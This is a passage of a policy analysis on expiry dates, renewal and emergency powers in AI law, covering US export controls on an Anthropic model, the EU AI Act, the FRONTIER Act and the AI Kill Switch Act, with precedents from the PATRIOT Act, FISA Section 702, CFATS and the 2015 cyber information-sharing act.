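The letter relied on two provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from foreign military intelligence services. Neither provision mentions dangerous AI models. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial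 review, so Anthropic would have had little chance of challenging the letter in court.

The stated reasons were national security and the risk that the models would be diverted. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks. The department authorized release to specific trusted partners, and on June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license, ending the restriction after 18 days.

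The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, saw this as an argument for legislation. It described the government's evaluation of the alleged flaw as "obscure, unclear, and debatable" and wanted a published process that companies could follow in advance. The underlying claim is that a government will use unlimited powers over dangerous models if it has no limited ones.

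The June directive supports part of this claim. Officials were worried about a jailbreak but had no safety law to use, so they used an export law with no fixed expiry date and no right to a hearing. Under section 8, the Secretary would have had to justify the order in writing, tell Congress within three days and say what would end the order. He could also have limited it to the uses that worried him, although a restriction on foreigners might still have led Anthropic to disable the models for everyone.

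It is harder to show that a bounded power would have kept the government from using the unbounded one. The section's exclusivity clause would not stop officials from using export law if their main concern was foreign access, which is the kind of reason they gave in June. The Michigan orders are a further warning, because the Department of Energy kept a plant open for well over a year by repeatedly using a power with a 90-day limit.

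The directive also lasted less time than it might have under section 8. A provisional order can last 45 days, and an official who has made a formal public finding of catastrophic risk may find it embarrassing to reverse. One case can't settle whether this would happen. But officials may come to treat the time limit as the normal length of an order, when it is only the longest an order can run before someone has to decide again.

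### Powers in the EU and the AI Kill Switch Act

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The Commission can use this power without an emergency. Before it asks a provider to reduce a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". Under the article, a restriction or recall need only be necessary and appropriate, though EU law also requires it to be proportionate. The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, and if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

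Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction and requires no criteria for lifting it. A provider can challenge the restriction in the EU courts, but it stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. If the Commission had restricted Northfield's model, Northfield would have had to persuade officials or judges that the reason for the restriction no longer applied, whereas under section 8 the restriction ends unless the Secretary acts.

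The Commission could choose a milder measure, such as requiring a better filter, long before anyone was making a toxin, so it has less reason than the US Secretary to exaggerate the danger. The Act sets no expiry date for either a recall or a duty to maintain a filter, although the lack of one matters more for a recall.

An order to stop a model works only if the developer knows how to carry it out, which section 8 doesn't address. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN. This duty would apply all the time, whereas a shutdown order could come only after a catastrophic incident.

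Requiring an incident makes the power much harder to abuse, because officials could not use it on a forecast alone and a court could check whether the incident had happened. In Northfield's case, though, the order would come too late for the toxin's first victims. The two bills could be combined by keeping the shutdown duty and using section 8's finding to trigger an order. Neither bill could recall an open model from everyone who had already downloaded it.

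### Yearly renewal under the National Emergencies Act

A Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933, and that they gave presidents access to some 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the use of special powers under those declarations and set rules for new ones. A president must now name the statutes he intends to use, and an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless he publishes a notice that it will continue.

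Presidents have found national emergencies easy to renew. About 40 were in force in 2024, most of them supporting sanctions on foreign governments or individuals. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and by the end of 2024 presidents had renewed it 45 times. Renewing an emergency takes a one-page notice in the *Federal Register*, while a president who lets one lapse may have to give up the sanctions that depend on it.

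The 1976 act also let the House and Senate end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement, under which the House alone had overruled the attorney general's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

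Congress amended the emergencies law in 1985 to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Even the incoming Democratic majorities are at least 11 votes short of overriding a veto in the Senate and about 31 short in the House.

President Trump also used the act to declare a national energy emergency on his first day back in office in 2025. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), he cited high prices and inadequate supply. He also told agencies to use their emergency powers. The declaration did not save the Campbell order, because the Federal Power Act sets its own test for an emergency and a court could check the facts against it. Ted Kelly,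 a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund, told Grist that a president can declare an emergency as often as he likes, but what he can do depends on "what the real facts on the ground are".

Section 8 is also stricter than the National Emergencies Act, because renewing an order every 90 days requires evidence and reasons that a judge can examine, while the Act's yearly notice requires neither. But section 8 gives Congress no procedure for ending an order. The committees would receive copies and reports twice a year, but to lift an order against the president's wishes, Congress would have to pass a new law with enough votes to override a veto.

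Congress could avoid *Chadha* by reversing the default, so that an order ended after a second renewal unless both chambers voted to extend it. The president could not then prolong the order with a veto. But 41 senators could let an order on a dangerous model expire by blocking the vote, so a developer would need to persuade only those 41.

A court would be a better place for this decision. After the second renewal (day 312 in a case like Northfield's), the bill could require the Secretary to persuade a judge that the danger was still imminent before any further extension. By then he would have had more than ten months to gather evidence. If he still could not show why audits or a specific correction would be inadequate, the model should go back on sale.

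## Expiry dates and review clauses in AI law

A final emergency order under the FRONTIER Act lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce renews it, but the power to issue such orders does not expire. A legislature can put an end date on a whole mandate, on one power within it, or on neither, and can make that date easy or hard to postpone.

### If nobody acts

These clauses are easiest to tell apart by what happens if everyone forgets about them.

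| Device | If nobody acts | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard sunset | The law or power ends on a set date | Utah's AI Policy Act (in force) |
| Extension unless someone objects | The power continues for another term | The European Commission's power to change AI Act thresholds (in force) |
| Expiry tied to a condition | The law or power continues until the condition is met | The development pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (only proposed) |
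| Review without expiry | The law continues unchanged | The EU AI Act's periodic evaluations (in force) |

Utah's 2024 act requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. It was due to expire in May 2025. That spring the legislature moved the date to July 2027 and narrowed the law, so that doctors and other licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk conversations. The act covers how businesses use AI, not how developers build it. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models has a fixed expiry date.

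In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, developers could not deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight within about a year, so Congress could consider the plan long before the program expired.

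No major AI law in force appears to expire when a condition is met. The proposed pause would last until a new federal department was ready to regulate advanced AI. Someone has to decide when such a condition is met, which is the weakness of this kind of clause. If the department judged its own readiness, a cautious secretary could prolong the pause for years.

The choice between an expiry date and a review clause determines which side has to win a vote. To repeal a federal law that has no expiry date, its opponents need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. If the law has an expiry date, its supporters need the same votes and signature to extend it. In either case, 41 senators can usually block the bill, which keeps a law without an expiry date in force and lets a law with one lapse.

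### The EU's dates

Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold lasts for five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on this power at least nine months before the term ends, by about November 1, 2028. The power then continues for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects by about May 1, 2029. The same procedure applies to every later term.

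An objection would end only a small part of the EU's mandate. The Commission could no longer use delegated acts to change the threshold or the list of high-risk uses of AI. But the existing threshold and all of the providers' duties would remain. The Commission could still designate individual models and impose fines, because those powers have no end date.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission must also evaluate the AI Office by August 2, 2028, and the whole Act by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that. It can propose amendments, but if a review finds serious faults and nobody acts on them, the Act continues as before.

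The Parliament and the Council have to decide by May 2029 whether to object to another five-year term, but the first full evaluation isn't due until August. They will at least have the evaluation of the AI Office by the May deadline. The next term ends in 2034, a year after the second full evaluation is due, so that evaluation should be ready before they have to decide again.

The wording of a review clause can also favor one result. In the 2028 evaluation, the Commission must consider whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and whether it needs more resources, but not whether any of its powers are unnecessary. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary's review of the thresholds must determine "whether an increase is warranted". So whatever the evidence, the European review is more likely to lead to a larger mandate and the American one to a smaller one.

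### Three-year sunsets in the June draft

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, relied heavily on automatic expiry dates. According to the Cato Institute, most of its major provisions would have expired after three years, and Congress could have renewed most of them.

One of these provisions would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI is a Commerce Department office that already tests models with companies' voluntary cooperation. Under the draft, it would have evaluated models, licensed the outside auditors, briefed Congress on safety incidents and suggested updates to the definitions of who was covered.

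The three-year expiry would also have applied to the developers' duties to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits, the preemption of state laws on AI development, and a requirement that large developers give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models.

The draft would have given a longer term to an older law, extending the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That act lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.

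### Whether the FRONTIER Act expires

The July bill dropped the expiry clauses. The last section of the House of Representatives text, section 9 on state laws, sets no end date. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists no expiry for any other part.

A December news article by Keith created some doubt about this by reporting that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, had criticized "a three-year preemption provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act". Fiefia was almost certainly talking about the June draft. He had signed a letter against its three-year freeze that same month, and six days before Keith's article, Broadband Breakfast had attributed the three-year term to the draft, not the July bill.

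The two texts are easy to confuse because Congress never voted on the draft as a whole and its sponsors split it into separate bills. In September, Saxena described the three-year preemption and the FRONTIER Act as parts of one package.

Trahan's rewrite could bring a sunset back, but its full text was still not out at the end of November.

For now, the bill has only the Under Secretary's regular reviews of the framework requirements and the coverage thresholds. The Act and its preemption would continue even if either review were late or badly done.

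### Which parts expire together

A sunset on safety duties can have opposite effects depending on what happens to preemption.

| Federal safety duties | Preemption of state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Continues | Developers follow only the federal rules |
| End | Ends | States can regulate again |
| End | Continues | Nobody regulates |
| Continue | Ends | States can add to the federal rules |

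If safety duties expired while preemption remained, developers would face neither federal nor state rules on those subjects. This would resemble the ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill, except that it could happen without Congress passing anything further.

The June draft avoided that result by ending both on the same day. A state law that Congress has preempted normally stays on the books, so California could have resumed enforcing SB 53 without passing it again. The change would still have been abrupt, because developers would have switched from reporting to one government to reporting to several others, some of which might have let their expert staff go in the meantime.

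Giving preemption and the federal duties the same end date protects the states only if Congress renews both or neither. A developer that disliked audits but wanted uniform rules would have reason to lobby Congress to renew preemption alone. Congress could guard against this by stating in the law that preemption applies only while the federal duties are in force. A later Congress could delete that sentence, but it would have to do so openly.

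Section 9 of the July bill has no delayed effective date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers, however, would have a year before they had to publish a framework or hire an auditor. During that year, a state could not impose new duties on those subjects even though the federal ones had not begun. Such a condition would also close this gap if it delayed section 9 until the corresponding federal duty took effect.

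A floor largely avoids the problem, because once the federal rule expires, state laws no longer have a federal minimum to meet. The July bill's ceiling would still apply, because it doesn't depend on whether any federal duty exists.

### What three years means for the technology

The organization METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates put the doubling time near four months.

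Over three years, task length grows 512-fold if it doubles every four months (nine doublings) and about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months (just over five).

| Period | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Three years | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| Five years | 380-fold | 33,000-fold |

If AI models can do one hour of skilled work when a law passes, then by the time it expires they could do about 35 hours if progress follows the slower rate, which is less than a working week. If progress follows the faster rate, they could do 512 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks. A model capable of 35 hours of work might fix a fault in a program, while one capable of 512 hours might carry out a research project, and a regulator would have to consider what it did over several months without supervision.

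These are extrapolations, and nobody knows whether either trend will last three more years. They are even less reliable over the EU's five-year term, by the end of which the task lengths projected from the two rates differ by a factor of 86. A 512-fold increase in task length also doesn't make a model 512 times as dangerous. But even the slower rate would give Congress good reason to doubt that rules written for today's models will suit those sold in three years.

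### What three years means for a regulator

A three-year limit leaves much less working time for an agency that has to write rules, license auditors and hire staff. Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027, with a three-year sunset added, and the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier of very large developers' safeguards nine months later. The latest dates the bill allows would then be as follows.

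| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | The bill becomes law |
| December 2027 | Rules on safety frameworks and verifiers are due |
| July 2028 | Large developers must have published frameworks and hired auditors to check compliance |
| April 2029 | Very large developers must have hired a verifier |
| October 2029 | The first verifiers' reports are due |
| April 2030 | The second reports are due |
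| July 2030 | The law expires |

A committee that held its first renewal hearing in January 2030 might have only one verifier's report on each very large developer, so it could not tell whether a fault in that report was a passing mistake or a lasting weakness. The June draft was a little faster, with audits starting a year after passage and continuing every six months, but that would still have left the first year without any.

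A three-year-old law could therefore be out of date before its regulator had learned much, but some parts would age faster than others. The compute threshold would go out of date quickly, as developers learned to build equally capable models with less compute. A duty to report the theft of a model would be as useful in 2030 as in 2027, and the reports would become more useful as they accumulated.

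That is a reason to update the threshold often and keep the reporting duty for longer. A single three-year sunset clause does neither well, because it leaves the threshold unchanged for three years and then ends the reporting duty just as its records start to show trends.

### Cato's objection

The Cato Institute usually welcomes limits on regulators, but its strongest criticism of the June draft was that so much of it would expire. The draft would have created offices, licenses and audit procedures that might have ended soon after they started working. Cato warned that the expiry dates would leave the system to "volatile political winds" and could erase any progress it had made.

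The timing in the example above supports this. The Congress elected in November 2028 and the president who takes office in January 2029 would decide on renewal, and neither would have had any part in the original compromise.

An expiry date can also weaken an institution before the date arrives. A specialist with an offer from a frontier lab may not want a government job that could disappear in two years. An organization must hire experts and build testing tools to become a licensed verifier, and it may not recover the cost if its only guaranteed customers leave after a few reports. Both the draft and the July bill protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits, and a verifier would want to know whether that protection would continue after the law expired.

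Developers would have an incentive to delay fixes as the law's expiry date approached. If a verifier found a serious weakness six months before that date, and correcting it would take nine months, the developer might promise to start and then wait to see whether Congress renewed the law. Federal law generally preserves penalties for violations that happen before a temporary statute expires, but a verifier's recommendation is not an order, so a slow response might not be a violation.

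A law can also lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The cybersecurity act of 2015 expired at the end of September 2025 during a dispute over government funding, and Congress revived it six weeks later with a short extension. Roll Call reports that political objections to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have helped delay a longer renewal.

Cato thought that experts within government could make regulation more careful, and an office cannot do that if its experts leave before finishing their first studies. None of this would be a problem for someone who thinks the institutions should not exist, but Cato did not take that view of CAISI.

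### The states' objection

State legislators complained that three years was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the December panel, according to Keith. Fiefia worried that states would be unable to respond to new risks during that time.

Some states would have to wait longer than three years. Under the July bill, a state may not "adopt or enforce" a preempted law. If Congress combined that wording with a three-year sunset and passed the bill in July 2027, a state could not approve a law in 2029, even one that would take effect only when preemption ended in July 2030. Texas, which holds regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, would have to wait until January 2031 unless the governor called a special session. Congress could shorten the wait by letting states adopt laws that take effect on the day preemption expires.

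Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. He argued that state lawmakers had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled on technology. The freeze would end after three years, so "generational" fits better if Congress renews it. By then companies would have built their compliance around one set of federal rules and would have strong reasons to oppose a return to fifty sets of state rules.

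Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But he concluded that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good, even with the three-year limit.

The sponsors argued that the states would get something in return. According to Broadband Breakfast, they hoped that binding transparency and audit duties, and a freeze of three years instead of ten, would make the exchange politically workable. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who opposed the preemption, told Roll Call that a national standard should protect "at least as much as it preempts". By that test, the length of the freeze matters less than what the federal duties achieve while it lasts. If the first audits come after a year, the states will have given up their power for a third of the term before getting much in return.

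Cato and the states both object to the draft's expiry date. Cato is concerned that it would end the new institutions too soon, while the states don't want to wait that long to get their power back. Congress could satisfy both by setting separate dates, for example seven years for CAISI and the safety duties and two years for preemption.

That would upset the political bargain. Many companies would accept federal duties because they expect relief from state laws, and they would have less reason to accept them if the relief ended five years earlier. From the third year onward, developers would also face both the federal rules and whatever the states added. That is reasonable if the states' laws remain as similar as they are now, but it would be harder to defend if they started to conflict.

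### The case for a deadline

Legislators rarely reopen a law that causes no scandal. A sunset clause forces them to review it, and by then they should know more than when they passed it. These clauses matter most for mandates that address foreseeable or merely possible risks, because a deadline gives Congress an occasion to drop the rule if no evidence of harm emerges.

An expiry date can also help a bill pass. A senator who doubts that audits will prevent a catastrophe may accept them for a trial period, especially if the requirement ends without another vote.

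In a modest example of reconsideration, Utah's legislators kept their AI act but reduced a duty they had imposed only a year earlier. They might have made the same change without the approaching expiry date, since legislators often revise new laws after complaints.

A regulator's mandate can still expand under a sunset clause, because renewal requires a new bill and legislators can amend that bill to cover more harms and companies or to grant more powers. A legislator whose proposal has no chance on its own may find it easier to pass as part of a renewal that her colleagues feel they have to support. A permanent law gives legislators fewer opportunities to add such proposals.

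A renewal vote doesn't guarantee serious thought. If the deadline is close and the law's supporters can point to one frightening incident, members of Congress may extend it without reading the audits. A sunset clause works best when Congress has decided beforehand what evidence it wants and who should collect it.

### Criteria for renewal

The FRONTIER Act would already produce much of this evidence, but it has no expiry date. Congress could add one and require a renewal review based on four criteria.

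| Criterion | Reason to renew | Reason to narrow or end |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Serious incidents continue, or developers detect them sooner | Nearly all reports concern trivial failures |
| Audit findings | Auditors find serious weaknesses and developers correct them | Repeat checks confirm that there is little to find |
| Cost | Small compared with what the developers spend on AI | High, or heaviest for companies that pose little risk |
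| Use of powers | Officials use a power when its conditions are met | Courts often overturn its use, or a cheaper power would do |

The Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report on critical safety incidents, starting by January 1, 2028. Its figures would be anonymous and combined, so a rise from 20 incidents to 60 could mean that models had become more dangerous or that developers had become better at reporting. A renewal review should therefore look at how serious the incidents were and how long each developer took to notice them. If developers began to notice breaches within hours, rather than after weeks as in the Hugging Face case, the law would be worth keeping even if reports had increased.

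**Audit findings.** Every verifier's report must list weaknesses and recommend corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe its planned response, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. Congress could count how many serious weaknesses verifiers found and how many of them developers corrected. If verifiers found none, the developers' practices might be sound, or the verifiers might have been lenient because developers choose and pay them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would already report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. It could also arrange for a second team to repeat a sample of the assessments.

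The bill doesn't require a report on compliance costs. Developers could supply the figures, but the GAO should check them because developers would have an interest in overstating them. The same cost can also be a much larger burden for a smaller company. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a very large developer at the bill's minimum AI spending for that category, $10 billion over three years, would pay 0.6 percent of its AI budget. A large developer at the minimum for its category, $1 billion over three years, would pay 6 percent. If the smaller company's models had caused no incidents, Congress might keep the law but raise the spending threshold.

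The Secretary's twice-yearly reports to Congress on emergency orders would include the results of hearings and lawsuits. An emergency power that nobody has used may still be worth having, so the number of orders should be compared with the number of times verifiers referred an imminent risk to the Secretary. If there were no referrals in three years, the power was probably harmless and may yet be needed. If there were six referrals and the Secretary acted on none, either the verifiers were too easily alarmed or the Secretary was too slow, and Congress should find out which before it renews anything.

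Congress could apply these criteria to each power separately. After three years, it might find that verifiers had corrected serious security faults, but that one of the listed harms was still supported only by argument. It could then renew the security audits and, for that harm, keep only disclosure and incident reporting, which would continue to produce evidence at a lower cost.

An agency that might be closed should not write its own review. Under the June draft, CAISI would have briefed Congress on incidents and gaps in its own authority while its existence depended on renewal. The GAO has no such stake and could deliver its findings a year before the expiry date. That is twice as long as the EU institutions have under Article 97, which leaves six months between the Commission's report and the deadline for an objection. Congress could also vote separately on renewing the existing mandate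 and on expanding it, so that members who wanted to keep the audits did not have to accept new powers as well.

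## Expiry dates in security law

Congress put expiry dates on security powers long before it considered them for AI. It used them in its response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later in programs to protect chemical plants and computer networks. Most of these powers remained in force past their first deadline, and some expanded.

### The PATRIOT Act's first deadline

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Lawmakers who thought the bill had moved too fast secured an end date of December 31, 2005, for 16 of its surveillance provisions. Other parts never had an end date, including a power to search a home and tell the owner later.

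After two short extensions, Congress renewed the law in March 2006, making 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and setting the other two to expire at the end of 2009. One of these allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The second, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Congress set the same expiry date for a third power, which it had added in 2004 for foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

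The renewal debate did lead to some scrutiny. Congress gave companies a way to challenge section 215 orders in court and told the Justice Department's inspector general to audit several FBI powers. In 2007 the inspector general reported widespread errors in the use of national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records without a judge's approval. Those letters had no expiry date, so the audit might never have happened if other powers had not been up for renewal.

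Congress gave up that leverage over the 14 permanent provisions after a little over four years. Narrowing them after that would require a new law.

### How section 215 came to cover ordinary phone calls

The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk since late 2001, on the president's authority alone. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what people said. In May 2006, eleven weeks after Congress renewed section 215, the surveillance court agreed that the section allowed this collection.

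When Congress renewed the section, it added a safeguard requiring the records to be "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Government lawyers argued that the entire database was relevant because analysts could not find a suspect's unknown contacts without searching everyone's calls. The court agreed, which let the government collect nearly all call records under a power to obtain particular ones.

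This was expansion by reinterpretation, which needs no vote. An end date can't prevent it, because officials and judges can reinterpret a law at any time before it expires. Expansion by renewal happens when the legislature writes a wider power into the extension.

Renewing a law can also protect a new interpretation of it. Congress extended section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011. The administration had prepared a classified explanation of the phone program, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to other members, so many of them voted without knowing how the government read the law. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed the program in 2013, government lawyers argued that Congress had approved their reading by renewing the text. A federal appeals court in New York rejected that argument in May 2015 because lawmakers cannot endorse an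 interpretation they have had no real chance to learn about. The court held that section 215 did not authorize the program.

By then an independent federal oversight board had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

The next deadline, June 1, 2015, helped undo the expansion. The provisions lapsed for about a day before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could request only records connected to a specific search term. In 2018 the agency deleted three years of records from this smaller program because companies had sent it some that it had no right to hold, and early in 2019 it stopped using the program.

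Congress moved the next deadline from December 2019 to March 15, 2020. The House and Senate then passed different bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and all three provisions lapsed. The FBI could still use them in investigations begun before the deadline. For new cases, it went back to a narrower 1998 law covering businesses such as hotels and car-rental firms.

The section ended 18 years after Congress created it, and its most controversial use ended five years before that. The deadlines mattered in both cases, but the 2015 deadline had much more effect than the four before it because by then the public knew what was at stake.

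### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. The government also collects the messages of Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, and agencies can later search for those messages. Congress created Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date.

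| Law | New end date | Main changes in scope |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | The FBI needed a court order to read Americans' messages in some criminal cases; agencies could resume collecting messages that only mentioned a target if Congress did not object |
| April 2024 | April 20, 2026 | More kinds of company had to assist; the law now expressly covered the international drug trade and the vetting of foreign travelers; stricter rules applied to FBI searches |

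Each later renewal expanded the power and added restrictions on it. In 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant for most searches for Americans' messages failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

Surveillance under Section 702 also grew in ways that needed no renewal. The government reported about 89,000 targets for 2013, and by 2025 there were 349,823, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A federal oversight report mentions a "highly sensitive technique" that the government was first authorized to use in 2022, midway between two renewals (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026).

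The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that agencies have stretched a temporary counterterrorism power to cover drugs and cybersecurity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). This criticism is only partly fair, because the 2008 text covered foreign intelligence in general, so agencies could pursue foreign hackers without reinterpreting it, and Congress itself voted for the drug provision in 2024.

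A clearer case of reinterpretation is what counts as a search. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, agencies used filters to pick out Americans' messages from larger sets of results without recording this as a search, which let them avoid the rules on approval and auditing. The surveillance court objected in March 2026, in a ruling that is still secret, but approved another year of collection, according to a WIRED report that Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* summarizes.

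The filters also cast doubt on the best evidence that the deadlines worked. The FBI's recorded searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, as Congress debated renewal and then wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law. They rose to 7,413 in 2025. If some agents were using filters instead, the real fall was smaller than the recorded one.

### The deadline of April 2026

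As the April deadline approached, President Trump wanted an 18-month renewal without changes, while a group of House Republicans insisted on a warrant requirement. Republican leaders tried and failed to pass a five-year extension. Congress then extended the deadline by ten days, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports, and later extended it again to June 12.

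On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal of Section 702, in a bill that also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, partly because of a dispute that had little to do with surveillance. Democrats would not extend the power while Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security background, was Trump's choice for acting director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*.

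Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but the surveillance continued. Congress had provided that existing orders would stay in force until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court had approved the latest yearly certifications on March 17, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

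Companies' cooperation was less certain. Some carriers had warned in the spring that they might stop collecting data if the law lapsed. Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Chuck Grassley predicted "high-stakes litigation" and a possible interruption, Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. The government had a good precedent. Yahoo made the same challenge after section 702's predecessor expired in 2008, and the Brennan Center, which wants tighter limits on the program, notes that the surveillance court ruled against the company. Defense One (2026) reports that it was also unclear in June whether agencies could add new targets under the old certifications.

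Before the lapse, the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted the Joint Chiefs of Staff as warning that losing these powers would "significantly impair U.S. security". According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. The government has not yet lost the power in practice, so his testimony doesn't refute the warning, and the first six months after the lapse provide almost no evidence of how much the country needs section 702.

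By mid-November Congress had not decided whether to put a renewal into the yearly defense bill. Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat who will lead the House Intelligence Committee from January, would prefer to renew the law before then, but expects "a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. The expiry date has already given supporters of a warrant more bargaining power. They no longer need the votes to amend a working law, because the government needs their votes to have the law at all.

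### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, known as CFATS, were closer to AI safety law because they put duties on private companies. Congress authorized the program in 2006 for three years, out of concern that terrorists might attack a plant or steal chemicals for a bomb. Companies that held dangerous chemicals above set amounts had to report them. If the Department of Homeland Security judged a site high-risk, its owner had to write a security plan and accept inspections.

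Congress extended the program repeatedly, and by 2023 it covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. That July the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. The Senate tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, partly because he wanted Congress to check whether the program duplicated others. The program's authority expired on July 28.

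Inspections stopped at once, and companies no longer had to report their chemicals or keep to their plans. The department also lost its power to screen people with access to the chemicals against the terrorist watch list. By its account, it had been carrying out about 160 inspections and checking about 9,000 names a month. More than a third of those inspections, it said, found at least one security gap. It could still offer advice to companies that wanted it.

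Those figures measure lost oversight, and no attack is known to have resulted from it. This is weak evidence in either direction, because such attacks were very rare while the program was running. Companies could spend less on security after the lapse, but nobody seems to have measured how much they saved. The main chemical industry association asked for the program to be restored, because its members had already paid to comply and could not run watch-list checks themselves. Two years after the lapse, Congress had not done so.

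### Sharing information about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged companies to share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, by protecting them from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing. Companies had to remove personal information first. According to Lawfare (2025), Congress set the act to expire after ten years because of concerns about the powers it granted.

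The act lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Companies could still share information during the lapses, but Mayer Brown (2025) advised that they were protected only for what they had shared beforehand. The Department of Homeland Security kept its sharing platform running.

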